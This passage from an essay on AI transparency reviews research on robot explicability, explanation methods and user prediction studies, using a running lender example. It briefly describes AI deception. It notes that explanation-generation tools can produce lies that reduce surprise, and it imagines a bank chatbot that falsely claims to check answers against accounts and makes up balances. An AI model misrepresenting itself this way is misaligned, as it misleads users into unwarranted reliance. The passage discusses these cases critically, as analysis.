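Sreedharan and colleagues tested this last point with online participants. They told people that the robot might have tasks other than fetching coffee or mail, and added a plant and a trash bin to the map. Of 30 people who saw the robot take an odd route that ruled out the mail, 27 answered that it was fetching neither coffee nor mail. Of 31 who saw a sensible route, 28 correctly answered that it was fetching coffee. Because participants had been told that there might be other tasks, the study shows how people reason once they suspect an unknown task, but not how often they would suspect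 one unprompted.

Two further studies are less convincing. The first tested the formulas' implication that a roundabout plan is more surprising when the observer can see more of the better plans the robot passed up. On a scale from 0 to 10, 22 people rated their surprise at 8.2 when the map allowed more such plans and 7.6 when it allowed fewer, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The second tested whether behaviour that fits two goals is as explicable as behaviour that fits only one. The difference in surprise was not significant (p = 0.4), but with only 63 people this is weak evidence of no difference.

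Of the three scores, predictability is the closest to transparency as defined here. Explicability measures only a lack of surprise, and people can be unsurprised for the wrong reasons. All three scores also cover a single episode, so none measures stability. For legibility and predictability, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest carrying the observer's updated probabilities into the next episode. Explicability is harder to extend because people may be less surprised when they see similar odd behaviour again, even if they understand it no better.

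### Changing the observer's model or the robot's behaviour

In an example from *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a person expects a robot to go straight to its goal, but the robot prefers another route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. The robot could take its preferred route and tell the person about the arm, or go straight as the person expects.

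Telling the person is *model reconciliation*, in which an explanation works by correcting the observer's model. A planning model has separate features, such as the goal and each action's cost and preconditions, and a message can state whether the robot's model includes one of them. If π is the plan, M the observer's model, μ a set of messages and I a score such as explicability, the robot looks for messages that make

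I(π, M + μ) > I(π, M).

The plan stays the same, but it makes more sense to an observer who has understood the messages. A single message might be enough here: "I can't go through the gap with my arm out."

Some robots can weigh explaining their preferred behaviour against doing what the observer expects, which Sreedharan and colleagues call *balanced planning*. Suppose the robot's preferred route carries a penalty of 8, the expected route carries 12 because the robot has to fold its arm, and an explanation adds 2. Taking the preferred route and explaining it then has the lower total, 10 against 12. If the observer is busy and interrupting them adds 5 instead, the total rises to 13, and the robot should take the expected route.

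A robot that goes straight avoids surprising anyone today, but the observer still doesn't know about the arm and may mispredict the robot in the next room. The explanation takes more effort now but also helps with future cases, so it does more to keep expectations stable. Sreedharan and colleagues remark that explicable behaviour can be seen as a "white lie" when the observer's model is wrong, because it reinforces the mistake.

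Fitting each decision to what the applicant expects would be ruinous for a lender, and unfair. But the lender could change its rule for everyone to match a common expectation. If nearly all applicants believe that a missed payment stops counting after five years, the lender could make that true, though it might then predict repayment less accurately. This would make the system more transparent without sending applicants any letters of explanation.

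Either approach requires an estimate of what people believe. The book covers cases where the robot has incomplete information about the observer's model, learns a substitute from data, or assumes a typical observer. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from many people's feedback will suit an individual, because people differ so much in how they expect a task to be done. A lender that sends the same letter to thousands of applicants will likewise correct some misconceptions and miss others.

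The inequality above doesn't require the messages to be true. Sreedharan and colleagues show that the same tools can generate lies, including some that might help a team of humans and robots. A firm that only tried to reduce surprise could therefore do so by misleading people. Testing people on new cases makes this deception easier to detect, because people with a false model of the system will usually get some predictions wrong.

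### Counting correct predictions

A prediction test gives the simplest measure of accuracy:

accuracy = number of correct predictions ÷ number of new cases

Suppose two customers of the lender, Ines and Tom, know roughly how it decides. Ines thinks income must be at least twice the debt, plus 20 for each missed payment. Tom thinks income must be at least four times the debt and nothing else counts. Each predicts the lender's decision on ten new applications, with income and debt in thousands as before.

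| Income | Debt | Missed payments | Score | Decision | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0 | 640 | Approve | Right | Wrong |
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 650 | Approve | Right | Right |
| 45 | 5 | 2 | 595 | Refuse | Right | Wrong |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 605 | Refuse | Wrong | Wrong |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 645 | Approve | Right | Right |
| 25 | 15 | 0 | 605 | Refuse | Right | Right |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 650 | Approve | Right | Wrong |
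| 50 | 10 | 2 | 590 | Refuse | Right | Wrong |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 580 | Refuse | Right | Right |
| 80 | 20 | 1 | 660 | Approve | Right | Right |

Ines scores 90% and Tom 50%. Since the lender approves half of these applications, Tom does no better than someone who answers "approve" every time. Ines's rule is close enough to the lender's formula to be useful.

Now suppose Ines says she is 80% sure of each answer and Tom says he is 95% sure. Ines is slightly underconfident, while Tom's confidence exceeds his accuracy by 45 percentage points. The *Brier score* combines accuracy and confidence. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

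- Ines: (9 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.10
- Tom: (5 × 0.05² + 5 × 0.95²) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.45

Someone who was 50% sure of every answer would score 0.25, so the lender would improve Tom's score just by convincing him that he has no idea how it decides.

To find out whether someone's expectations are stable, one has to test them on more than one version of the system and at more than one time. If the provider cuts the penalty for a missed payment from 40 points to 20, three of the ten decisions change from refusal to approval, and Ines's accuracy drops to 80%. Tom has learned nothing, but his accuracy rises to 80% because his rule happens to suit a formula that gives missed payments less weight.

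The result also depends on which cases the tester chooses. Tom would get every case right if all the applicants had a high income, no debt and a clean record. For a fair test, the tester should use the kinds of cases that customers face, include some near the cut-off, and report the best score a person could get by always giving the same answer.

### What roboticists measure

Some roboticists already treat transparency as the user having an accurate mental model of the robot. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson report in *Robot transparency* that designers struggle to work out what their own robots are doing just by watching them, and that untrained users struggle too. So building a system or spending time around it doesn't guarantee accurate expectations.

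Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving robot transparency*, showed observers a simple live display of a robot's decision-making. The display substantially improved understanding, both among people who watched a video of the robot online and among those who watched it in person. This is good evidence that designers can influence users' mental models. A stricter test would remove the display and ask observers to predict the robot's behaviour in a new situation, which is harder than understanding the robot while the display is running.

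*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire for measuring how transparent robots are to users. It cites a definition by Wortham's group, in which transparency is how far users understand a robot's "ability, intent, and situational constraints". The questionnaire began as 64 statements about explainability, legibility, predictability and how well people felt they could form a mental model of the robot. In the first experiment, 322 people saw pictures of a robot heading to its charging station. The researchers used their answers to reduce the list to 26 statements in three groups: illegibility, explainability and predictability. The statements about mental models did not form a separate group.

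In the second experiment, 901 people watched a video of a real robot and answered in English, German or Italian. They rated the version designed to be transparent about two points higher than the other on the seven-point scale. The three-part structure fitted the English and Italian answers well and the German ones less well. Further tests suggested that people who answered in different languages may have interpreted some statements differently, so scores should be compared between languages with caution.

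The TOROS questionnaire measures how transparent a robot seems, not whether people's expectations of it are correct. One statement reads, "I feel confident in predicting the robot's next moves." Tom would presumably agree strongly with the same statement about the lender. In the first experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues varied the robot's explainability and its predictability separately, and explainability had the larger effect on how predictable people said the robot was (effect sizes of 0.12 and 0.07). The comparison calls for caution because the two changes may not have been equally strong. Still, it suggests that explanations can make people feel able to predict a robot whether or not they can. Using TOROS alongside a prediction test could help identify people like Tom, who would rate the system highly but predict it poorly.

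### Can anyone require an expectation?

One could accept all of this and still object that an expectation is a fact about users, so nobody can require it of a system. Two lenders could use the same formula, and one might do better in a prediction test only because its customers talk to each other more. It seems unfair to hold the other lender responsible for the difference.

Wortham and Theodorou note in *Robot transparency, trust and utility* that British public guidance, the EPSRC Principles of Robotics, requires robots themselves to be transparent, and they ask what this means in practice. The objection that a robot or a formula doesn't contain its users' beliefs is correct, but a transparency requirement can apply to providers or deployers, with people's predictions as evidence of whether they have met it. Similarly, a highway authority can't control what each driver thinks, but it can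 show a new sign to a sample of drivers and redesign it if most of them misread it.

Providers and deployers have a lot of influence over users' expectations because they decide how complicated the rule is, how often it changes, whether to announce changes and what to tell people about its limits. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (Ashok, Babel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten selected studies of robots that talk using large language models. None of the reported instructions to the models described the robot's body or the limits of what it could sense, do or know. A robot that speaks fluently may lead users to overestimate these abilities, and its developers are best placed to correct that.

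But they can't assume disclosure will be enough. Ashok and colleagues observe that intending to be transparent isn't the same as being transparent in an interaction. A robot that describes its actions both aloud and on a screen may give people more information than they can take in.

The objection does rule out requiring every user to have accurate expectations, since some will ignore whatever they are told. A reasonable requirement would set a level of accuracy for a representative sample of users under stated conditions, and call for comparing their accuracy with that of people without the provider's information. Separate requirements would have to cover the decisions themselves, because a lender that refused everyone could be perfectly transparent once its customers learned to predict every decision.

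## Whether a system can have one without the other

A lender that refused everyone would be easy to explain as well as easy to predict, because a single sentence would do for both. Usually the two qualities are less closely linked, and every combination of them occurs:

| | Users know what to expect | Users do not know what to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable | A short formula that the lender publishes and applicants can use | The same formula kept secret; a readable formula with 300 factors |
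| Not explainable | Paracetamol, whose mechanism nobody fully understands | A self-driving car whose failures follow no pattern; a chatbot that gives a false account of itself |

### Cases that separate the two

Suppose the lender keeps its three-input formula secret and sends refusals without reasons. The system is still explainable, because any of the lender's clerks could write a letter that correctly explains a refusal in terms the applicant could follow. But applicants can only guess what the system will do. As Robbins (2019) points out in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, hand-written rules are opaque only if the institution using them hides the reasons. The lender could largely end the guessing by publishing the formula.

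Publication does much less for a readable formula with 300 factors. Suppose the factors are independent and matter equally, the scores roughly follow a bell curve, and the lender approves half of all applicants. Someone who can keep track of *k* factors and knows nothing about the rest then predicts the right decision with probability

1/2 + arcsin(√(*k*/300)) ÷ π.

With five factors this is about 54%, barely better than chance, and reaching 75% takes 150 factors. A program could still work out what change would have got an applicant the loan, so refusals can still be explained. The lender could also put a calculator on its website, and applicants who used it would know what to expect without understanding the rule.

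*The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) lists reasons why people can't follow an algorithm, including secrecy, mathematics that even engineers can't interpret, and a lack of technical training. A calculator helps people who lack technical training.

Lift passengers press 4 and expect to reach the fourth floor, though few know how the controller decides which call to answer first. They don't need the explanation, but a lift engineer knows it, so the lift is explainable and isn't an example of the opposite combination, expectations without explainability. Esposito makes a similar remark about cars and washing machines, and recalls that programmers used to call software "transparent" when it worked so well that users didn't notice it.

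Medicines are a clearer example. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) observe in *Justifiability and AI* that people have trusted paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. People trust medicines like this because of clinical trials, regulators and their own doctors. Patients can therefore expect a normal dose to relieve pain, but they have much less evidence about doses or kinds of patients that the trials left out.

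Suppose a bank's chatbot tells customers that it checks every answer against their account, when it only produces plausible text. The customers feel well informed and stop checking the answers. A prediction test would reveal their mistake, because they would expect correct balances where the chatbot makes them up. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that language models can mimic human explanations instead of giving the actual ones. If the chatbot had said nothing about itself, the customers would have understood it no better, but they would probably have kept checking its answers.

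The same paper describes six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's success depends mainly on how winding the road is, and another's on the fog, so passengers can tell in advance which trips to avoid. Two of the others succeed and fail in a complicated pattern, or in no pattern at all. If a neural network drives such a car, its owner may be unable to explain a crash or predict the next one.

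### Does built-in explainability produce sound expectations?

One reason to demand explainability is the hope that people will learn what to expect from an explainable system. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Someone can explain the system's behaviour to its users.
2. The explanation reaches them.
3. They understand it.
4. What they learn from it also holds for new cases.
5. Therefore they have accurate and stable expectations.

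This works for applicants who have read the published formula and can do the sums. But making a system explainable completes only the first step, and the secret formula already fails at the second because applicants cannot read it.

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explaining as a search through networks of knowledge. In this model, the search can fail even if the people involved have all the relevant knowledge, communicate perfectly and have the same incentives. More knowledgeable explainers may find it harder. This theoretical result doesn't show how often real explanations fail, but it shows that better communication alone might not be enough for understanding.

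An explanation can also be true and understandable to its reader but no use for the next case. Our applicant learns that owing 3,400 less would have been enough, and tells a friend who has the same debt and missed payment but an income of 30. The friend pays off 3,400, scores about 600 and is also refused. With that income, the friend would have had to clear the whole debt. The friend needed to know the scoring rule, but the letter explained only the applicant's refusal. Even the rule would be out of date as soon as the lender changed a weight without announcing it.

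*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* goes further, arguing from cases like these that when a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether anyone can explain it afterwards. This is right for a customer deciding whether to use the robot, but less convincing for the engineers, who need to know what went wrong before they can fix it.

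### Explaining without seeing inside

Esposito uses human conversation to argue that an explanation doesn't have to reveal how the machine works. A colleague who explains a decision restates the matter in a way that answers the question, without disclosing their neural processes or even all of their thoughts. The explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or take the discussion further. Esposito considers it a double standard to ask more of machines. If a program can produce explanations afterwards, developers also don't have to simplify the model and lose performance.

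One reply is that a machine may have no reasons to restate. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* considers the view that giving a reason shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. That view assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and the paper argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet that condition. It recommends treating these methods' outputs as something else, such as causal explanations, because users who take them for reasons may form false expectations and rely on the system too much.

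The comparison with people also leaves out that human reasons are useful partly because they commit people to future decisions. If a loan officer refuses an applicant because of a debt, the officer is expected to decide differently once the applicant has paid it off, and colleagues may notice if that doesn't happen. A program that writes letters about a separate model makes no such commitment, but the lender can, by promising the loan to anyone who makes the stated change within six months. Applicants could then rely on the letter even if the program wrote it without any information about the model's internal workings. This seems to me the best version of Esposito's proposal, although it works only for explanations that tell people what to change.

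### Does a good record make explanation unnecessary?

The opposite argument starts from results:

1. The system has been right in most cases so far.
2. New cases will resemble the old ones.
3. People will turn its correct outputs into correct decisions.
4. Correct decisions are all that matters.
5. Therefore nobody needs an explanation.

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) describes several philosophers who defend versions of this argument. Alex London points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, and that a less accurate diagnostic system would harm patients by missing diseases, even if it gave good explanations. Maya Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, without examining how the model works.

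A more careful version relies on more than past results. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán argues that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs in most cases, and "not merely a matter of track record". *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) ties this propensity to the kinds of cases in which people use the system, and allows new evidence to overturn a judgement that it is reliable. Expert knowledge counts as evidence too. In Buijsman's example, a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well in a test, but it still wouldn't count as reliable on this view, because experts don't consider facial structure a reliable sign of criminality. But using expert knowledge in this way requires knowing what the program bases its scores on, which is already part of an explanation.

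Two systems can have the same average success rate even if users can predict one much better than the other. In a simplified version of the driving example, there are eight equally common kinds of road. One car always succeeds on five of them and always fails on the other three, so passengers who know which are which can predict every trip. Another car succeeds on the same share of trips, but at random, so passengers can do no better than predict success every time and be right 62.5% of the time.

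People also generalise from a system's record to new tasks in ways that don't match how it performs. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected almost 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks and trained a model to predict when people would change their minds. They used it to estimate that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable language models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them. Those language models are now old, but people could misjudge newer ones in the same way.

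In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic, while a better one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user asks the weaker model ten arithmetic questions, and it answers all of them correctly. Impressed by the better model, the user asks it ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, and it answers 20 of the 30 correctly. The better model can do everything the weaker one can, but its record in use is worse because the user expected too much of it.

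*Right answers for bad reasons.* Robbins imagines someone who chooses a chess move because it makes the board look balanced. The move may be the best available, but nobody should take that player's advice on the next one. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the same point about predictions of people's behaviour, and adds that a well-founded forecast of what will probably happen can still turn out wrong. A single result, correct or incorrect, therefore tells us little about whether the reasons behind it were good.

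A system with a good record can also become inaccurate if its reasons are bad. Suppose the lender's network refuses everyone who has recently moved house. Of 100 such applicants, 80 would have failed to repay, so the network is right in 80% of these refusals. Then a large employer opens nearby and brings in 300 more movers, of whom only 30 would fail to repay. The network is now right in 110 of 400 refusals, or 27.5%. Staff who knew that it was penalising house moves could have predicted this drop when the employer announced its plans.

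Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but argues that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people decide what to do with its outputs. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

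Relying too much on a system can be just as harmful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with AI help. Those whose system was 85% accurate did worse and put in less effort than those whose system was 75% accurate. Telling people how accurate a system is may not help much. In another study, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

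These results are good evidence that correct outputs don't always lead to correct decisions, but weaker evidence that explanations are the remedy. Buijsman cites a few studies in which explanations designed for the task reduced over-reliance, but concedes that common methods have made little difference. Buijsman replies that those methods didn't give people real understanding. That may be true, but the claim is hard to test if an explanation counts as real only when it helps. The recruiters might also have done better if they had simply known which kinds of candidate the system misjudged, and that is a matter of transparency.

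A lender's track record gives little help to a refused applicant who wants to challenge the decision. Robbins compares this to a nurse who asks why a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient and is told that the surgeon is the best in the world. Buijsman grants that knowing what data the lender used may be enough to correct a factual mistake. But applicants who accept the facts and dispute the reasoning need to know what that reasoning was. One proposal would let applicants suggest a different decision rule and test it against the system's own. Buijsman replies that it would be hard to tell how the two rules differ, or why the alternative is better, if the system is opaque.

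If an opaque system still produces better outcomes once these difficulties are taken into account, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. Buijsman argues that it is better to use such systems where their outputs don't dictate the decisions that need explaining, rather than abandon them. One health insurer's system pays straightforward claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. Anyone whose claim fails can therefore get reasons from the person who rejected it. Our lender could likewise use a network to approve the easy applications and have staff decide the others.

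### Which decisions need explaining, and to whom

Robbins would go further and drop the general principle that AI must be explainable. On this view, a decision needs explaining, not the person or system that makes it. Robbins asks for a reason when one child hits another, but not when a child suddenly starts to dance. Requiring all AI to be explainable would also rule out useful systems whose decisions carry little risk. One such system listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster.

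Robbins argues that this system can't cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest, the patient is no worse off than without it. But a footnote credits the philosopher Seumas Miller with the concern that operators might take the absence of an alert to mean that there is no cardiac arrest. They could then miss one they would otherwise have noticed. Explaining each alert wouldn't prevent this, but telling operators how often the system misses cases might. So users can need accurate expectations of a system even where Robbins is right that it needs no explanations.

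Robbins's best-known objection is that a lender can check whether an explanation is acceptable only if it already knows which considerations may count. If it knows that, it could write them into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning. But knowing that missed payments may count doesn't tell the lender whether each should lower the score by 20 points or 40, and fitting a model to past loans can help settle that. Staff can also recognise the applicant's height as a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. The objection does hold against using an opaque network where a simple formula with fitted weights would do equally well.

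Robbins and Cheon also disagree about who should get the explanation. Robbins wants it to go to the person using the system, who can then accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the output. A loan applicant who hears that their debt is too high for their income usually can't judge whether the limit is reasonable. Cheon replies that the lender's staff need explanations to keep control and make their own decisions, but applicants also need them to tell whether their trust is warranted. Applicants may need background knowledge as well, but they still need the explanation.

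Cheon treats trust as a normative expectation in Luhmann's sense, which is more than a prediction that the system will work. People who trust something can feel betrayed when it fails, not just disappointed as they might be if they merely relied on it. A trusted party deserves trust only if it is competent and responds to the interests of those who count on it. A formula can't respond to people's interests, but the lender and the institutions that supervise it can. Cheon agrees that a pill needs no explanation if it is safe and effective and people know when to take it. But loan applicants also expect fair treatment, and Cheon argues that they can't tell whether an opaque algorithm is treating them fairly.

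Babic and colleagues object that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Paracetamol shows that it isn't necessary. To show that it isn't sufficient, they imagine a simple, readable algorithm for allocating donated organs that weighs all the right factors but also penalises patients who drive red sports cars. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. This is a good objection to using explanations to increase trust, but it hardly affects Cheon, who cares whether trust is warranted. The explanation serves that purpose here by giving patients a reason to withdraw their trust. Cheon also treats explainability as a duty that other duties can outweigh, for instance when a more accurate diagnosis or a faster emergency response matters more.

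### Publishing what the system is for

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, argue that explanations of single decisions take for granted choices such as the lender's cut-off of 620. They propose that institutions publish four things, which our lender could do even if it used a neural network:

- the goals of the system and the limits on them, such as making a profit without discriminating
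- how it turned these goals into something measurable, such as counting a loan as unpaid after three missed months
- how well the system meets the goals, and how the lender tested it
- proof that the lender applies the same rule to everyone

Loi and colleagues accept that any lending system based on statistical predictions will refuse some people who would have repaid. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, they argue that such a refusal can still be just if the system as a whole is justified and the lender applies it consistently. Making an exception for the manager's son would be inconsistent. Retraining the model could also undermine consistency, since the same applicant could get different answers in different months, so they want institutions to announce such changes and justify them by a considerable improvement.

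Buijsman objects that this information helps people challenge a system but not a particular decision. Loi and colleagues largely accept this limit, because they want to help the public judge whether a system is justified and don't claim to replace other kinds of explanation. Their proposal also only partly helps users form sound expectations. If the lender reports that 10% of its decisions are wrong, applicants know how much to trust its decisions in general, but not whether it will approve their applications. The commitment to announce changes is more useful to applicants, because it lets them know when their expectations may be out of date.

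### What each contributes

Suppose an applicant earns 45, owes 10 and has missed one payment. They know the formula, work out that they will score exactly 620, and apply. But the language model that reads their bank statement records an income of 40, so they score 610 and the lender refuses them.

The applicant's expectation of how the lender decides helped them judge, before there was a decision to explain, that it was worth applying. It also lets them see now that something has gone wrong, but not what. The letter explaining the decision lists an income of 40, which they can prove is a mistake. An applicant with no idea how the lender decides could use the same letter to correct the error, as long as they read it.

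Explanations can also expose a bad rule that everyone predicts correctly. If patients had noticed that owners of red sports cars waited longer for organs, they might have assumed that the cars signaled a medical risk. Only the reason for the rule would show them that the penalty was arbitrary. A passenger in a self-driving car has a different need. Before the car turns onto a foggy mountain road, they have to decide whether to let it drive, so an explanation after a crash would come too late.

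## What experiments show about explanations and users' predictions

Explanations of earlier trips could still help that passenger, provided people learn from them what the car will do next. Over the past decade, researchers have tested whether people do learn this way, though mostly with apartment prices, film reviews and quiz questions instead of cars. Their answers depend a lot on what they measured. Suppose the lender gives half of its loan officers an explanation with every score. It could then compare the two groups on four outcomes:

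- *Prediction accuracy* is how often officers correctly say what the formula will do with a new application.
- *Trust* is how far they believe the scores, or act on them.
- *Satisfaction* is how good they think the explanations are.
- *Error detection* is how often they notice that a score is badly wrong.

An officer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. They may like the explanations but learn nothing from them, or trust the formula less because they now understand it. Only prediction accuracy directly measures whether officers have accurate expectations. Detecting errors takes extra knowledge. An officer may correctly predict a score of 650 for an applicant who lost their job yesterday, but to spot the error they must also realise that job loss matters and that the formula ignores it.

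### Readable models and prediction

The largest early test is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the selling prices of apartments in New York. About a fifth worked alone. The others had help from a model that used either two facts about each apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and they saw either its formula or only its output. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference between these groups came from how the model looked on the screen.

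After practicing on ten apartments, participants guessed what price the model would predict for new ones. Those who could see the two-input formula guessed more accurately than the other groups (p < 0.001). Those who could see the eight-input formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. The pattern was the same when the experiment was repeated with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

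This is good evidence that a readable model can improve people's predictions if it is also short. But the formula stayed on the screen while people guessed, so part of the task was arithmetic using weights of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. A pilot for the third experiment gives a hint of what people remember. Participants priced each apartment before seeing the model's figure, and those who had seen the short formula on earlier apartments came closer to that figure, presumably because they had learned the weights. This is one of the paper's more encouraging results for transparency, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered it a nuisance and redesigned the experiment to prevent it.

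In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five ways of explaining neural networks to 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The two tasks were to predict whether a network would call a film review positive and whether it would put a person's income above $50,000. In half of the tests, students studied 16 examples of the network's behaviour, predicted its output on new cases, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and predicted the new cases again. In the other half, they predicted what the network would do when someone edited an input. The network was wrong on half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed by working out the true answer.

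Without explanations, students predicted the network correctly 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. Two methods produced a clear gain:

- LIME, which fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around a single case, added 11 percentage points for incomes (p = 0.014).
- A method that shows the most similar known case added almost 10 points for edited inputs (p = 0.032).

Hase and Bansal grouped their 2,166 responses in two ways and made 20 comparisons. If no explanation had any effect, about one comparison in 20 would still pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, so the two that passed are modest evidence that some explanations had an effect. But most estimates were uncertain by eight points or more in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

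One explanation was correct but did not help students predict how the network would rate an edited review. The network had rated the original review positive, and a method called Anchor explained that the word "bittersweet" was enough for that rating. The edited review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and a few other changed words, and the network rated it negative. Anchor's rule covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so students could not use it to predict the rating of a review without the word. After seeing explanations from the various methods, 7 of 13 students predicted the change.

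### Catching the model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included apartments that the model priced badly. The model's price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the output (p = 0.003). Seeing a formula therefore made people worse at correcting this mistake, even though the short formula had made the model easier to predict. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

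The later experiments help explain this. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every apartment's price before they saw the model, and those shown the formula no longer did worse. In the fourth, some of the 800 people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again did worse when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when the warning was shown.

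Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The figures in the formula may distract people from the apartment itself. People who have just predicted the model's price accurately may also start from that price when they set their own, and here it was much too high. The disadvantage still appeared in the fourth experiment, which did not ask anyone to guess the model's output, so distraction is probably at least part of the cause.

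These results don't mean that the lender should hide its formula from its officers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that they could invent such awkward apartments only because they had read the formula and seen that it overvalued bathrooms. Their results support two simple precautions. Officers can record their own view of an application before they see the score, and the lender can flag applications with unusual combinations of facts.

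### Trust and satisfaction

People can say they trust a model more without following it more closely. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-input formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who saw only the eight-input model's output. Yet the two groups followed their model's prices equally closely, and the difference in stated confidence was not significant in a repeat of the experiment.

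Explanations can raise stated trust even when they have no content. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people with a background in information technology to plan meals for an imaginary mother using a nutrition app. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." To test how far people would follow the app, the researchers had it recommend a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad.

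| People out of 10 who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it reached its results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Found the scope and content of the explanations just right | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups are small, and Eiband and colleagues report no tests of statistical significance. If explanations made no difference to the choice of lunch, a split as uneven as 0 and 4 between two groups of ten would occur about 9% of the time. But people with nothing to understand were at least as ready to say they understood, which is a good reason not to rely on asking people whether they understand. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none.

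Explanations can also lower trust when, unlike the empty sentences in the nutrition app, they don't look like reasons. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

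Users' satisfaction with an explanation is an equally poor guide to what they have learned from it. Hase and Bansal had their students rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in correct predictions, which is compatible with no relationship. A combination of several explanations had some of the highest ratings but no clear effect on accuracy.

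Whether an explanation raises or lowers trust also depends on what the user expected beforehand. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built the E-meter, a program that rates how positive a text is by adding up weights for individual words. They had 41 people write about an emotional experience. One group saw only a meter for the whole text, and the other also saw words coloured according to their weight. Everyone rated the mood of their own text and the mood the E-meter had assigned to it. The gap between these ratings, *v*, measured how far the program had violated their expectations. Springer and Whittaker then fitted this equation, in which *w* is 1 for people who saw coloured words and 0 for the others:

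perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74*v* − 1.41*w* + 1.06*vw*

When the meter's rating matched the writer's own (*v* = 0), the equation gives a perceived accuracy of 7.0 without colours and 5.6 with them. When the ratings were three points apart, it gives 1.8 without colours and 3.5 with them. The colours therefore made the meter seem more accurate to people whom it had surprised, but less accurate to those who had been content with it.

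The second effect may have been an improvement, although Springer and Whittaker describe it as a harm. One participant had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the program counted "thrilled" as very positive. The program does ignore context, and someone who knows this should be able to predict its ratings better, even if they trust it less. An earlier study with 12 students supports this reading. Only half of those who saw just the meter formed an accurate idea of how the program worked, and one wondered whether it was responding to their tone of voice. Many of those who saw coloured words from the start understood it correctly. But neither study asked people to predict the rating of a new text, so they don't show whether the unsettled users had better expectations.

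In a companion paper, Springer and Whittaker's *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), 100 people tried both versions. They expected the version with coloured words to work better, but no longer thought so after using it. The paper suggests that users may benefit from simpler feedback at first, which hides possible errors while they form a rough idea of the system. This would spare beginners some confusion, but it would also keep them from learning to expect those errors.

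### Expectations of language models

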